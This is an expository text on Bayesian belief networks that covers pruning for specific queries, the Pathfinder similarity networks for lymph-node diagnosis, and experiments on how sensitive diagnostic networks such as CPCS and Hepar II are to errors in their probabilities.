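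The remaining variables form the network a → b → c ← e ← f, with an arrow from c to d. The original network contained a loop through smoking, lung cancer, c, breathlessness and bronchitis. The pruned network has only one path between any two variables, and a program can solve such networks in polynomial time.

Other variables can be removed because they are d-separated from the targets. If the doctor knows only that the patient smokes and asks about lung cancer, the trip to Asia and tuberculosis are irrelevant, since their only paths to lung cancer pass through unobserved colliders. The rest of the diagram, apart from smoking and lung cancer, is barren, so the answer is the row for smokers in the lung cancer table.

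D-separation alone often leaves variables that aren't needed to answer the question. If the doctor asks how likely the patient is to smoke and has no evidence, d-separation removes only the trip to Asia and tuberculosis, because all the other variables depend on smoking. Removing barren nodes as well leaves only smoking.

A nuisance node is harder to remove. Suppose the doctor knows only that the X-ray is abnormal and asks about lung cancer. Bronchitis and breathlessness are barren, and the evidence reaches lung cancer along the path d ← c ← e. The trip to Asia, tuberculosis and smoking lie off this path, but the calculation needs their tables because they determine how common tuberculosis and lung cancer are. Marek Druzdzel and Jaap Suermondt, who coined the name "nuisance nodes" for such variables, originally wanted to leave them out of explanations.

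A program can fold nuisance nodes into the variable where they join the path, called their anchor. Smoking folds into lung cancer. The trip folds into tuberculosis, which then folds into c:

P(c | e) = P(c | e, b) P(b) + P(c | e, not b) P(not b)

For example, suppose that 1% of patients have been to Asia, and that tuberculosis affects 5% of them and 1% of the others. The probability of tuberculosis is then 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.04%. The table for c shrinks from four rows to two. If the patient has lung cancer, c is certain, and otherwise it has a probability of 1.04%. If half of patients smoke, and lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, the overall probability of lung cancer is 5.5%. Only the network e → c → d remains. If the X-ray is abnormal in 98% of patients with either disease and 5% of the rest, the probability of lung cancer after an abnormal X-ray is about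 49%, as it would be in the full network.

Folding is this easy only when the nuisance nodes form a tree. If they contain a loop, the program must run a separate calculation to get the anchor's new table. It can do so in advance and store the result, because the new table doesn't depend on the evidence.

Two further steps use the evidence itself. In evidence absorption, once the doctor knows that the patient smokes, the program can keep only the smokers' rows in the tables for lung cancer and bronchitis and delete the arrows from smoking to both. The program can also fill in any value that the evidence implies. For instance, if the patient is male, it can fill in that he is not pregnant, and if a car starts, that its battery is not empty.

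| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Remove d-separated variables | Arrows |
| Remove barren nodes | Arrows |
| Find nuisance nodes | Arrows |
| Fold nuisance nodes into their anchor | Tables |
| Absorb evidence | Arrows to find the affected tables, then their rows |
| Fill in implied values | Tables, or knowledge of what is impossible |

Pradhan and colleagues used similar folding in Netview, their program for viewing part of CPCS at a time. An enlarged liver has several possible causes, and a view centred on one disease may leave out the others. Netview adds the effect of the omitted diseases to the leak. If the leak is 1%, and an omitted disease affects 10% of patients and enlarges the liver in half of them, the new leak is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. This is safe if the omitted disease is a nuisance node, but it loses information if the doctor has observed another sign of that disease,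 because the disease then lies on an active path. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledged that such views lose some information and planned to measure how much.

### Finding the tables a query needs

Pruning can also save work before anyone has assessed a probability. Analysts who build a network to answer one question have to interview experts for the numbers, and any table that the question doesn't need is wasted effort. Geiger and colleagues find the necessary tables with d-separation. They treat each table as if it were an uncertain quantity in its own right:

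1. Give every variable an extra parent, a dummy that stands for the contents of its table.
2. Find the dummies that the evidence does not d-separate from the targets.
3. Assess the tables that belong to these dummies, and ignore the others.

To find the probability of rain in the sprinkler network with nothing observed, the expert needs to assess only the tables for season and rain, which contain 3 of the network's 11 numbers. The dummy for rain points directly to rain, and the dummy for season connects to it through season. The dummies for sprinkler, wet and slippery are blocked because every path from them to rain passes through an unobserved collider, such as the sprinkler, where the arrows from its dummy and from season meet. If someone observes that the pavement is slippery, every dummy connects to rain, and the expert must assess all 11 numbers.

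Geiger and colleagues stress that a variable's value and its table can differ in relevance. Finding the sprinkler on would change the probability of rain, but until someone checks the sprinkler, its table does not affect that probability. Because d-separation is complete, the list of necessary tables is as short as it can be without looking at the numbers.

The arrows can even show which way some of the needed numbers push the answer. Bolt and Renooij (2017), in *Structure-based Categorisation of Bayesian Network Parameters*, first remove everything irrelevant to a query and absorb the evidence. They then sort the remaining parameters into those that can only raise the answer when they increase, those that can only lower it, those that the calculation doesn't use, and those whose effect depends on other numbers. (Raising and lowering here include leaving the answer unchanged.)

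For the probability of rain given wet pavement, slippery is barren, which leaves nine numbers:

| Numbers to increase | How many | Probability of rain given wet pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wet pavement when it rains | 2 | Rises |
| Chance of wet pavement when it doesn't rain | 2 | Falls |
| Chance of rain in each season | 2 | Rises |
| Chances for the season and the sprinkler | 3 | Depends on other numbers |

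The effect of a higher chance of the dry season depends on how much less it rains in that season and how often people run the sprinkler. For six of the nine numbers, though, an analyst can tell the direction of an error's effect from the arrows alone, and needs the tables only for its size.

### The 1997 experiment on CPCS

Pruning can help even when a user wants the probability of every variable, though it should help least there because every variable is a target. Lin and Druzdzel's method, relevance-based decomposition, picks one variable or a few as the target, prunes the network for that target, and calculates the probabilities of all the variables left. It then picks a new target from the variables it hasn't yet updated, and repeats the process until it has covered them all.

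In the chest-clinic network, suppose that only the X-ray result is known. If the target is the trip to Asia, the program folds smoking and lung cancer into the variable "tuberculosis or lung cancer" and needs only that variable, the trip, tuberculosis and the X-ray result. If the target is breathlessness, it folds the trip and tuberculosis into the same variable and needs the other six variables. Together, the two smaller networks cover all eight variables. Starting with bronchitis instead of breathlessness would waste time, because the network for breathlessness includes everything in the one for bronchitis.

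Lin and Druzdzel tested the method on CPCS. Their workstation had 384 megabytes of memory and couldn't hold the full network, so they used a subset of 360 variables that leaves out predisposing factors such as age and smoking. They argue this is realistic because a doctor can usually ask about such factors and a program can then absorb the answers. They generated 50 cases, each with ten randomly chosen findings, and calculated the probability of every variable in three ways. The times are in seconds.

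| | Whole network | Decomposition | Decomposition with nuisance nodes folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 464.5 | 32.5 | 24.1 |
| Median | 471.4 | 20.5 | 17.8 |
| Fastest case | 293.2 | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| Slowest case | 632.9 | 181.4 | 98.2 |

In the original table, the headings of the last two columns are swapped. Lin and Druzdzel write that folding nuisance nodes made the program over 30% faster, which fits only if 24.1 seconds is the time with folding. By mean time, the full method was about 19 times as fast as the ordinary calculation, and its slowest case took a third as long as the fastest case on the whole network.

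Many small calculations can be faster than one large one, even when they overlap, because joint tables grow exponentially with the number of variables. One table over 20 two-valued variables has about a million entries, while ten tables over 15 such variables each have about 330,000 in total. Smaller networks also fit better into a processor's fast memory.

The gain from decomposition depends on the shape of the network. On a randomly generated, highly connected network, the mean time fell from 213 seconds to 21, but in one of the 50 cases decomposition was slower, at 331 seconds against 265. Lin and Druzdzel also tried networks from Andes, a tutoring system that models what a student knows. Decomposition solved the ones that were too large for the ordinary algorithm, but on the others it made little difference and was often slower. Pruning for a specific question was still orders of magnitude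 faster on the Andes networks. Answering a specific question is also closer to what a doctor needs than computing the probabilities of all 360 variables in the medical network.

Lin and Druzdzel admit a flaw in the experiment. Before forming clusters, the clustering algorithm adds lines to the graph, a step called triangulation, and a poor choice of lines makes the clusters unnecessarily large. Their program did little to optimize this choice, and the lines it added depended on the order in which it received the variables, which pruning usually changed. They argue that the results are too consistent to be noise from triangulation. Consistency rules out luck but not a systematic advantage, since pruning might regularly have put the variables in a better order. The speedup is probably real, because smaller networks have smaller clusters, but with better triangulation it might have been well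 below 19-fold.

Pruning also adds repeated work, because each pruned network needs new clusters. A program that always uses the whole network can form its clusters once and reuse them for every patient. Pruning therefore suits questions that change better than a fixed set of questions.

### Building a network for each question

A more radical approach is never to build the whole network. Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992), in *From knowledge bases to decision models*, describe programs that store general rules and assemble a small network for each question. Under one rule in their program ALTERID, the crew of a DC-10 will report heavy smoke with probability 0.75 if an engine has a bearing fault and 0.01 if not. The rule covers every DC-10, whereas an ordinary belief network would need separate variables for each aircraft.

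ALTERID starts from the question and works backwards through the rules to causes whose values or probabilities it already has. It also works forwards from each of these variables to look for known facts that might be relevant to the question.

The 1994 paper *Generating Bayesian Networks from Probability Logic Knowledge Bases* (Haddawy, 2013) gives a simpler procedure and proves it correct. The procedure works backwards from the question to all its causes, then backwards from each piece of evidence, joining the new variables to those already in the network. This can't produce a barren node, because every variable it creates is the question, a piece of evidence, or a cause of one of them.

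In Haddawy's example, Holmes wants to know whether someone has burgled his house. The radio has reported an earthquake, and two neighbours, Watson and Moriarty, have phoned. The program applies the rule about neighbours and alarms once for each caller. It leaves out whether Holmes files a police report or recovers his goods, although the store has rules for both. The proof shows that the small network gives the answer that the whole store of rules implies.

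To provide this guarantee, Haddawy doesn't allow two rules to give separate causes of the same effect, because the rules' separate tables wouldn't cover the case where both causes are present. An expert must put all the causes into one rule. FRAIL3, another of the programs that Wellman and colleagues describe, lets experts write separate rules and combines them with assumptions such as the noisy-OR.

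Wellman and colleagues thought the greatest difficulty was keeping possibly relevant factors out of the model. They observed that in medicine, some chain of associations seems to connect any event to any other. The arrows can show that a variable has no connection to the question, but a program needs numbers or some other measure of importance to determine that a connection is too weak to matter. None of the systems they reviewed was ready for routine use.

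### How relevance changes with new evidence

A pruned network is guaranteed to give correct answers only for the evidence used to prune it. In the chest clinic network, when the doctor knows whether the patient smokes and what the X-ray showed, a test for bronchitis can't change the probabilities of tuberculosis and lung cancer. If the doctor then learns that the patient is breathless, the test can change them, because bronchitis would explain the breathlessness. The program must then restore the bronchitis and breathlessness variables and their probability tables.

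A program can remove some variables permanently. Van der Gaag and Meyer, in *The Dynamics of Probabilistic Structural Relevance*, distinguish paths that an observation blocks from paths that are blocked only because nobody has yet observed a collider or anything below it. Later evidence can open only the second kind, so if observed variables block every path between two variables, the two stay independent. For example, once a doctor has established whether the patient has tuberculosis, the trip to Asia has no further bearing on any other variable, and the program can drop it for the rest of the consultation. Only an unobserved collider separated bronchitis from the two diseases, so the program had to be ready to restore it.

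Meekes, Renooij and van der Gaag (2015), in *Relevance of Evidence in Bayesian Networks*, use the same kind of search to find which observations matter and which further tests could change the answer. Their example has two targets, three observations and three unobserved variables. One of the observations has no effect on the targets, so a mistake in recording it wouldn't change the answer. Testing one of the unobserved variables can't change the answer at present. Testing another could, even though the calculation doesn't currently use that variable's probability table. The result of that test would also make the irrelevant observation's table matter, so the program would have to prune the full network again.

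## Pathfinder: drawing the structure before assessing the probabilities

Pruning starts from an existing network, but for Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases, building the network was the hard part. Over 60 diseases can affect a lymph node, and a pathologist can look for about 100 findings under the microscope. A wrong diagnosis can be fatal. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, puts the chance of curing Hodgkin's disease at 90% with prompt treatment. If a pathologist mistakes it for a viral infection, the chance falls below 20% by the time the patient returns with major symptoms. In several studies, nonspecialists disagreed with experts on lymph-node diagnoses in as many as half of cases.

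David Heckerman and colleagues began Pathfinder in 1983, with the pathologist Bharat Nathwani as their expert. Pathfinder III assumed that all findings were independent given the disease, as the diagnostic programs of the 1960s had. Both men knew this was wrong, so Heckerman asked Nathwani which findings depended on which. Nathwani couldn't answer for some pairs, because each finding helped to distinguish a different group of diseases and he had "never thought about these two features at the same time before".

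This qualifies Pearl's claim that people judge dependence easily. Nathwani could do so easily only for findings that he used to tell similar diseases apart.

### Building a diagram from pairs of diseases

Heckerman's solution, called a similarity network, asks the expert only about familiar comparisons:

1. The expert links diseases that are easy to confuse, until a chain of links joins every disease to every other.
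2. For each linked pair, the expert supposes that the patient has one of the two diseases and names the findings that help to tell which.
3. The expert draws arrows between these findings wherever one depends on another even when the disease is known. This produces a small local diagram.
4. A program merges the local diagrams, keeping every finding and every arrow that appears in at least one of them.

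Heckerman illustrates the method with five causes of sore throat. Two of them, tonsillar cellulitis and peritonsillar abscess, are infections in and around the tonsils. The local diagram for this pair includes the patient's voice, which may be muffled, and spots on the palate. It has no arrows between findings.

The diagram for strep throat and viral infection is more complicated. A patient with a high fever or abdominal pain is more likely to look seriously ill, whichever disease they have, so arrows run from both findings to the patient's appearance. Fever by itself doesn't distinguish the two diseases, but it affects how a doctor should interpret the patient's appearance.

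Voice appears only in the first of these diagrams, so in the merged diagram it is independent of every other finding given the disease. Nobody has to ask the expert whether, given the disease, a muffled voice changes the probability of abdominal pain.

Most of Nathwani's local diagrams were small too. To distinguish two forms of Hodgkin's disease, for example, he needed only four findings, each a type of abnormal cell.

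### Why the merged diagram follows from the small ones

If a local diagram for two diseases shows two findings as independent given the disease, the findings are independent in patients with the first disease and in patients with the second. The judgement concerns only patients who have one of these two diseases, so other diseases don't affect it. If every local diagram contained the same findings, an arrow missing from all of them would mean independence given any disease.

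But local diagrams leave out some findings, and two omitted findings may depend on each other. *Knowledge representation and inference in similarity networks and Bayesian multinets* (Geiger and Heckerman, 1996) gives the example of a guard who watches spies, visitors, workers and executives enter a building. Among both workers and executives, women wear badges more often than men. Badges and gender don't help distinguish workers from executives, so the local diagram for that pair omits both findings and the arrow between them. The arrow appears in the diagram for workers and visitors, because badges help distinguish those two groups.

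The same reasoning works in general. If an expert omits two findings from the local diagram for a pair of diseases, the findings must behave identically in both. If they behave differently in some other disease, a local diagram along the links between diseases will include them. Otherwise, they behave identically in every disease and have no bearing on the diagnosis. This argument requires the links to join all the diseases.

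Heckerman proved that the merged diagram follows from the expert's judgements under five conditions:

| Condition | In Pathfinder |
|---|---|
| The patient has exactly one of the listed diseases. | Reasonable, because two diseases in one patient nearly always affect different nodes or different parts of a node |
| A chain of links joins every disease to every other. | Nathwani drew the links in about three hours. |
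| The arrows in the merged diagram never form a loop. | Heckerman's software gave a warning when they did. |
| No arrow points into the disease. | Nathwani included no causes of disease, though a network for liver disease might need heavy drinking. |
| Every combination of findings is possible with every disease. | False |

The last condition failed because some findings are impossible in some diseases, which puts zeros in the tables. Nathwani therefore spent over eight hours checking the merged diagram's independences by introspection, which the similarity network was supposed to spare him. He called the process "quite painful". Geiger and Heckerman later found a way to calculate diagnoses from a similarity network that contains zeros, although it is slower than their method for networks without them.

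It also matters what the expert means by saying that a finding has no bearing on the choice between two diseases. Geiger and Heckerman (1993) compare several definitions of irrelevance in *Dependence and Relevance*. Under one, two variables are irrelevant to each other if they are independent whatever we know about the values of other variables. Under a stricter one, they are irrelevant if we can split all the variables into two independent groups, with one of the pair in each. This holds exactly when no path connects the two variables in a network without superfluous arrows.

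Two fair coins and a note recording both results satisfy the first definition but not the second. The coins are independent, and they remain independent once someone reads the note, because the reader then knows both results. But the note depends on both coins, so the split required by the second definition doesn't exist. The two definitions agree if every variable has two values and every combination of values is possible.

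The proof of soundness doesn't show that the expert's judgements are true. Heckerman conjectured that limits on memory force experts to treat many things as independent "whether or not these assertions actually hold", which would keep their diagrams manageable. If so, a simple diagram may reflect the expert's thinking more than the disease. Heckerman answered that data can later correct the model.

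### Findings that are irrelevant only in some cases

The merged diagram is correct, but it no longer shows everything the expert said. Suppose the guard expects only spies, visitors and workers. Spies always wear badges to fool the guard, and visitors never have one. With invented figures for the workers, the chances of wearing a badge might be:

| Person | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 100% | 100% |
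| Visitor | 0% | 0% |
| Worker | 60% | 80% |

An ordinary belief network needs arrows from the type of person to both gender and badge, and another from gender to badge. The last arrow is needed only because of the workers, since the badge is independent of gender for spies and for visitors. This is a context-specific independence, meaning that it holds for some values of a variable but not others. Like the irrelevance of rain to wetness when the sprinkler is on, it appears only in a probability table, so d-separation doesn't reveal it. A reader would have to notice that the entries in the first two rows of the table are equal.

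A multinet keeps this knowledge in the structure by using a separate diagram for each group of possibilities. Here, the diagram for spies and visitors has no arrow from gender to badge, and the diagram for workers has one. Unlike a similarity network, a multinet includes every variable in every diagram, so the groups don't need to overlap.

The ordinary network needs 11 numbers: two for the type of person, three for gender and six for badges. The multinet needs nine: one for the chance that the person is a worker, five in the diagram for spies and visitors, and three in the diagram for workers.

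The multinet also reduces calculation. If the guard sees a badge but not the person's gender, a program has to average over the two genders only for workers. The reduction is tiny here, but Geiger and Heckerman point out that the number of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of variables, while the overhead of keeping several diagrams grows only linearly.

### How many numbers Pathfinder needed

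Heckerman used context-specific independence to reduce the number of probabilities Nathwani had to assess. For each finding, Nathwani sorted the diseases into groups within which the finding was equally likely, and gave one set of probabilities for each group. Heckerman calls this grouping a partition. In the sore-throat example, spots on the palate are equally likely in strep throat and tonsillar cellulitis, and equally likely among the other three diseases, so the expert gives two sets of probabilities instead of five.

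Partitions also made the probabilities more consistent. The chance of finding dead cells in a lymph node depends on how aggressive the disease is, because the immune system has time to clear them if the disease is slow. For Pathfinder III, Nathwani assessed each disease separately and gave slightly different probabilities to equally aggressive ones. He could rarely reproduce a probability to more than one significant figure, so these differences were noise, but the program treated them as evidence. For Pathfinder IV, he grouped the diseases by aggressiveness before assessing the probabilities.

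Heckerman recorded the work that went into each version:

| | Pathfinder III | Pathfinder IV |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Findings | 112 | 108 |
| Hours listing diseases and findings | 8 | 8 |
| Hours linking similar diseases | none | 3 |
| Hours drawing and merging local diagrams | none | 32 |
| Probabilities in the network | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities Nathwani assessed | 16,620 | 13,736 |
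| Hours assessing probabilities | 35–40 | 39 |

Representing the dependencies more than quadrupled the number of probabilities in the network, but partitions supplied over 80% of them. Nathwani therefore assessed fewer probabilities than he had for the simpler version. Sorting the diseases into groups took him about 4 of the 39 hours.

### Whether the new structure improved diagnosis

Heckerman compared Pathfinder III and Pathfinder IV on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A pathologist who didn't specialise in lymph nodes examined the slides and entered the same findings into both programs. Nathwani then rated, from zero to ten, how well each program's probabilities matched his own beliefs given those findings. He didn't know which program had produced which probabilities. Pathfinder IV averaged 8.94 and Pathfinder III 7.99, a difference that would arise by chance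 less than 1% of the time.

To estimate what the improvement was worth to patients, Heckerman had Nathwani assess how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Compared with following Nathwani's own judgement of the findings, relying on Pathfinder III was worse for a patient by 340 micromorts on average, and relying on Pathfinder IV was worse by 16. Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, so the improvement was worth over $6,000 per case.

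That figure depends on very few cases. Pathfinder III's best diagnosis agreed with Nathwani's in 47 of the 53 cases and Pathfinder IV's in 50. A difference in average loss at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

A bigger limitation is that Nathwani judged networks built from his own knowledge. The experiment shows that Pathfinder IV reproduced his reasoning better, but not that it diagnosed more patients correctly. In a separate study that used the true diagnoses, the nonspecialist's mistakes in recognising findings completely hid the difference between the two versions. For such users, help reading the slides might have mattered more than a better network.

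Heckerman also looked for the causes of the improvement in the 12 cases where Pathfinder IV's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points. In three of them, the pathologist had entered findings that depended on each other, which was the problem the new structure was designed to solve. In five others, the structure had helped Nathwani give better probabilities. For example, he could assess the colour of large cells more accurately for each type of large cell than for all types at once, which had required him to average in his head. Partitions contributed in four cases. In two, Nathwani had learned more about the diseases since building the earlier version.

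Geiger and Heckerman report that similarity networks also helped people to build diagnostic systems for other tissues, sleep disorders, eye diseases and gas turbines.

### Simplifying a structure when data are scarce

If the expert's judgements are right, partitions reduce the number of probabilities to assess without making the network less accurate. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, review structural changes that reduce this number by approximating a probability table. They tested five of these changes on the table for anxiety in a published network of cardiovascular risk. Anxiety has four parents: depression, high blood pressure, sex and sleep duration. Sleep duration has three levels and the others have two each, so the table needs 24 probabilities.

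The network's builders had estimated these numbers from about 205,000 Spanish health records. Drury and colleagues treated them as the truth and measured how closely each simplified structure could match them. Dividing their total error by the 24 rows gives the average error in the probability of anxiety:

| Change to the structure | Numbers needed | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
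| Drop one parent | 12 | 2.7 |
| Combine two parents into one yes-or-no variable | 8 | 2.1 |
| Combine all parents into one yes-or-no variable | 2 | 5.3 |
| Let each parent act through its own mechanism | 9 | 2.3 |
| Let groups of parents share a mechanism | 14 | 1.5 |

The noisy-OR is a special case of the fourth change. In Drury and colleagues' own scores, combining two parents was more accurate than this approach, although they write the reverse. Combining two parents also needed one number fewer. The best version replaced high blood pressure and sleep duration with a single variable for whether a person both has high blood pressure and sleeps more than nine hours.

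They recommend first looking for parents that have little influence and could be dropped, then considering ways to combine the rest. Experts can discuss such changes without giving any probabilities, so little work is wasted if a change turns out to be unsuitable.

The errors in the table are best cases, because a computer chose each structure and its numbers by comparing them with the true probabilities, which people who are short of data don't have. For example, the best parent to drop was depression, which a clinician would probably have been reluctant to remove from a model of anxiety. Anxiety is also rare in many of the rows, where an error of two percentage points could be large compared with the true probability.

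## Adding errors to the probabilities of a diagnostic network

If structure holds most of a network's knowledge, large errors in its probability tables should do limited harm. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013; originally 1996) tested this in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* by adding random errors to the probabilities in parts of CPCS, the medical network. They were surprised by how little the diagnoses worsened.

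### The 1996 experiments

Henrion and colleagues took three smaller networks from CPCS, with two, three and four diseases and 42, 146 and 245 variables. They added errors separately to three kinds of number:

- Links: the chance that a disease produces a finding.
- Leaks: the chance that a finding appears without any of the causes in the network.
- Priors: how common each disease is.

Adding an error directly to a probability could push it below 0 or above 1, so they added errors to its log-odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of this ratio:

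Lo(p) = log10[p / (1 − p)]

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 10, and subtracting 1 divides them by 10. The errors came from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, σ, of 1, 2 or 3. The table shows what an error of one standard deviation does to a probability of 0.8. About a third of the errors were larger than one standard deviation.

| σ | Odds multiplied or divided by | 0.8 becomes |
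|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.976 or 0.286 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 or 0.038 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9998 or 0.004 |

They made ten altered versions for each combination of network, kind of probability and level of error, which gave 273 networks including the three originals. They ran 291,200 diagnoses, which implies 3,200 test cases. The cases were simulated patients generated from the full CPCS network, so the true diseases were known. Each patient appeared at five stages of a consultation, from the first complaints to biopsy results.

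The score was the probability that a network assigned to the truth about each disease, averaged over all cases. Without errors, the average was 0.978 at the last stage, but only 0.22 at the first stage in the three-disease network.

The score fell with each increase in σ. Henrion and colleagues show the falls in graphs without stating their sizes, and call them "modest". Errors in the links did the most damage, though at σ = 3 errors in the leaks and priors also caused a sharp decline. Before any errors, the networks gave an average probability of 0.73 to diseases that were present and 0.97 to the absence of those that were not. The three kinds of error affected these two averages differently:

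| Errors in | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Fell | No detectable change |
| Leaks | No detectable change at σ = 1 or 2 | Fell |
| Priors | Fell slightly | Fell slightly |

On average, errors in the links weaken the evidence for a disease, because overestimating a link strengthens the evidence less than underestimating it by the same amount weakens it. Suppose a disease produces a finding with probability 0.8, and the leak is 0.01. The finding is then about 80 times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. An error that raises the link to 0.976 increases this ratio to 98, but an equal error in log-odds that lowers the link to 0.286 reduces the ratio to 29. Errors in the leaks instead strengthen the evidence on average, which leads to more false alarms.

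### Why the score fell so little

Henrion and colleagues give two main reasons why the errors had little effect. First, most of the correct probabilities were close to 0 or 1, where even a large change in the odds moves a probability by only a few points. Second, errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. To illustrate this, they compare two programs that diagnose patients who each have a 70% chance of a disease. Program A always answers 70%. Program B answers 100% for a random half of the patients and 40% for the other half. Both programs assign an average probability of 0.58 to the patient's true condition (for program A, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

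(The paper gives the sum as 0.56, a slip in arithmetic that doesn't affect the comparison.)

Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their score can reward wrong probabilities. In the example, a program that answered 100% for every patient would score 0.7, more than program A, although program A gives the correct probability. The score can therefore understate the damage done by errors that push answers towards 0 or 1.

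They also argue that if errors don't harm diagnoses, they shouldn't harm decisions. Programs A and B are a counterexample. Suppose an operation is worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above 90%. A doctor who follows program A won't operate on anyone, but one who follows program B will operate on half of the patients, and 30% of those won't have the disease.

Henrion and colleagues suspected that networks that predict effects from causes would be less robust than diagnostic ones, as would networks that don't rely on the noisy-OR. The researchers also tested only random errors, whereas experts' errors may all be in the same direction.

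### The same error in two patients

A small example shows how much the damage depends on the patient. Suppose that a patient has either gallstones or hepatitis, and that the findings are independent given the disease. The numbers are invented:

| | Gallstones | Hepatitis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of severe pain | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of fever | 10% | 60% |

The first patient has severe pain, and nobody has taken their temperature. The odds of gallstones are 0.6 × 0.8 to 0.4 × 0.1, or 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. If the expert wrongly enters 40% for the chance of severe pain in hepatitis, the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, but gallstones remain the more likely diagnosis.

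The second patient has both severe pain and fever. With the correct numbers, the odds of gallstones are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The same mistake reduces the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%, and hepatitis becomes the more likely diagnosis. The error divides the odds by four in both patients, but only the first patient's evidence was strong enough to leave the leading diagnosis unchanged.

A sensitivity function shows how a computed probability varies with one number in the tables. If x is the chance of severe pain in hepatitis, the probability of gallstones is 1.2 / (1.2 + x) for the first patient and 1 / (1 + 5x) for the second. For the second patient, hepatitis becomes more likely than gallstones once x passes 20%. For the first, gallstones remain more likely whatever x is, because their probability would still be 55% if every hepatitis patient had severe pain.

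Sensitivity functions always have the form

f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

where a, b, c and d depend on the rest of the network and the evidence. This is because an answer is one probability divided by another, and the product formula makes each of them change in a straight line as x changes.

### The Chan-Darwiche bound

Finding a sensitivity function takes calculation in the particular network. Chan and Darwiche (2011; originally 2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, prove a limit that holds in every network. Let x | u be an entry in the table of a two-valued variable, let y | e be any answer given some evidence, and write O for the odds before a change and O′ for the odds after it:

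|ln O′(y | e) − ln O(y | e)| ≤ |ln O′(x | u) − ln O(x | u)|

An error that multiplies the odds of one entry by k can multiply or divide the odds of any answer by at most k. In the gallstones example, changing the entry for severe pain from 10% to 40% multiplies its odds by six, and the odds of the diagnosis change by a factor of four.

To prove the bound, Chan and Darwiche first show that the slope of a sensitivity function is never steeper than

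P(y | e)(1 − P(y | e)) / [P(x | u)(1 − P(x | u))]

and then integrate. The formula shows which errors are dangerous. The top is small when the answer is close to 0 or 1, which helps to explain the 1996 result. The bottom is small when the table entry is close to 0 or 1, so small errors in such entries can have large effects on uncertain answers.

One of their examples is a network for a fire alarm. When someone reports that people are leaving the building, but there is no smoke, the network gives a 50% probability that someone has tampered with the alarm. Raising the general rate of tampering by 1.6 percentage points, from 2% to 3.6%, raises that probability by 15 points, to 65%.

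The bound can't by itself explain why the CPCS networks tolerated such large errors, because it covers only one error at a time. The limits for several errors multiply, so ten errors that each double the odds of an entry could change the odds of an answer by a factor of up to 1,024. Henrion and colleagues altered many entries at once, often by a factor of ten or more, so the combined limit would have allowed almost any answer. The robustness must have come largely from strong evidence and from errors cancelling each other. *Global sensitivity analysis of uncertain parameters in Bayesian networks* (2025) proposes studying many uncertain numbers together, because changing them one at a time misses their joint effects.

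### What the average hides

Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the 1996 experiment on Hepar II, a network with 70 variables that covers 11 liver diseases. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose as they added errors, probably because the errors tended to make rare diseases look more common. But for individual patients, the order of the most likely diseases changed.

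They then tested Hepar II and seven networks learned from other medical data with a stricter score, the share of patients for whom the network's most likely diagnosis was correct. Accuracy fell in all eight as the errors grew, although errors with σ below about 0.2, which typically change the odds by a factor of up to 1.6, made little difference. Making the probabilities too moderate did the most harm, random errors did less, and making the probabilities too extreme, as overconfident experts do, did the least.

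*Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* (Kipersztok and Wang, 2001) also criticises the average score, and questions the size of the errors in the 1996 experiment. At σ = 1 and above, most of the altered probabilities are close to 0 or 1, which is a poor model of an expert's uncertainty. Kipersztok and Wang tested three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems and found that some were more sensitive to imprecise probabilities than people had believed.

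Zero probabilities are especially dangerous. In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters*, Oniśko and Druzdzel rounded all the numbers in Hepar II to coarser and coarser scales. In one version they left the resulting zeros in place, and in the other they replaced each of them with a very small probability.

| Values allowed | Correct diagnoses, zeros kept | Correct diagnoses, zeros replaced |
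|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1 | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0, 1 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

The network was right in 59.5% of cases when its numbers were rounded to the nearest hundredth. It therefore kept most of its accuracy even when every probability was either "almost never" or "almost always". A true zero is much worse than a very small number because it rules out a disease whatever the other findings are. Rounding 0.001 down to 0 is an infinitely large error on the log-odds scale, so the Chan-Darwiche bound does not limit its effect. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng, 2013) reports a follow-up test that left every 0 and 1 unchanged, after slight changes to Pathfinder's numbers had seemed to make its diagnoses much worse.

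### Comparing errors in the numbers with errors in the arrows

Henrion and colleagues concluded that identifying the right diseases, findings and relationships is "much more important" than precise numbers. Their experiment couldn't show this, because the arrows were correct throughout. The altered tables also kept much of their numerical information. For example, if two links of 0.95 and 0.05 receive errors with σ = 1, the stronger link has a 96% chance of remaining stronger.

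In the companion paper, *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) did examine one error of structure, by testing the networks on patients who had diseases that the networks left out. Performance fell modestly, and they describe the effect of large errors in the probabilities the same way.

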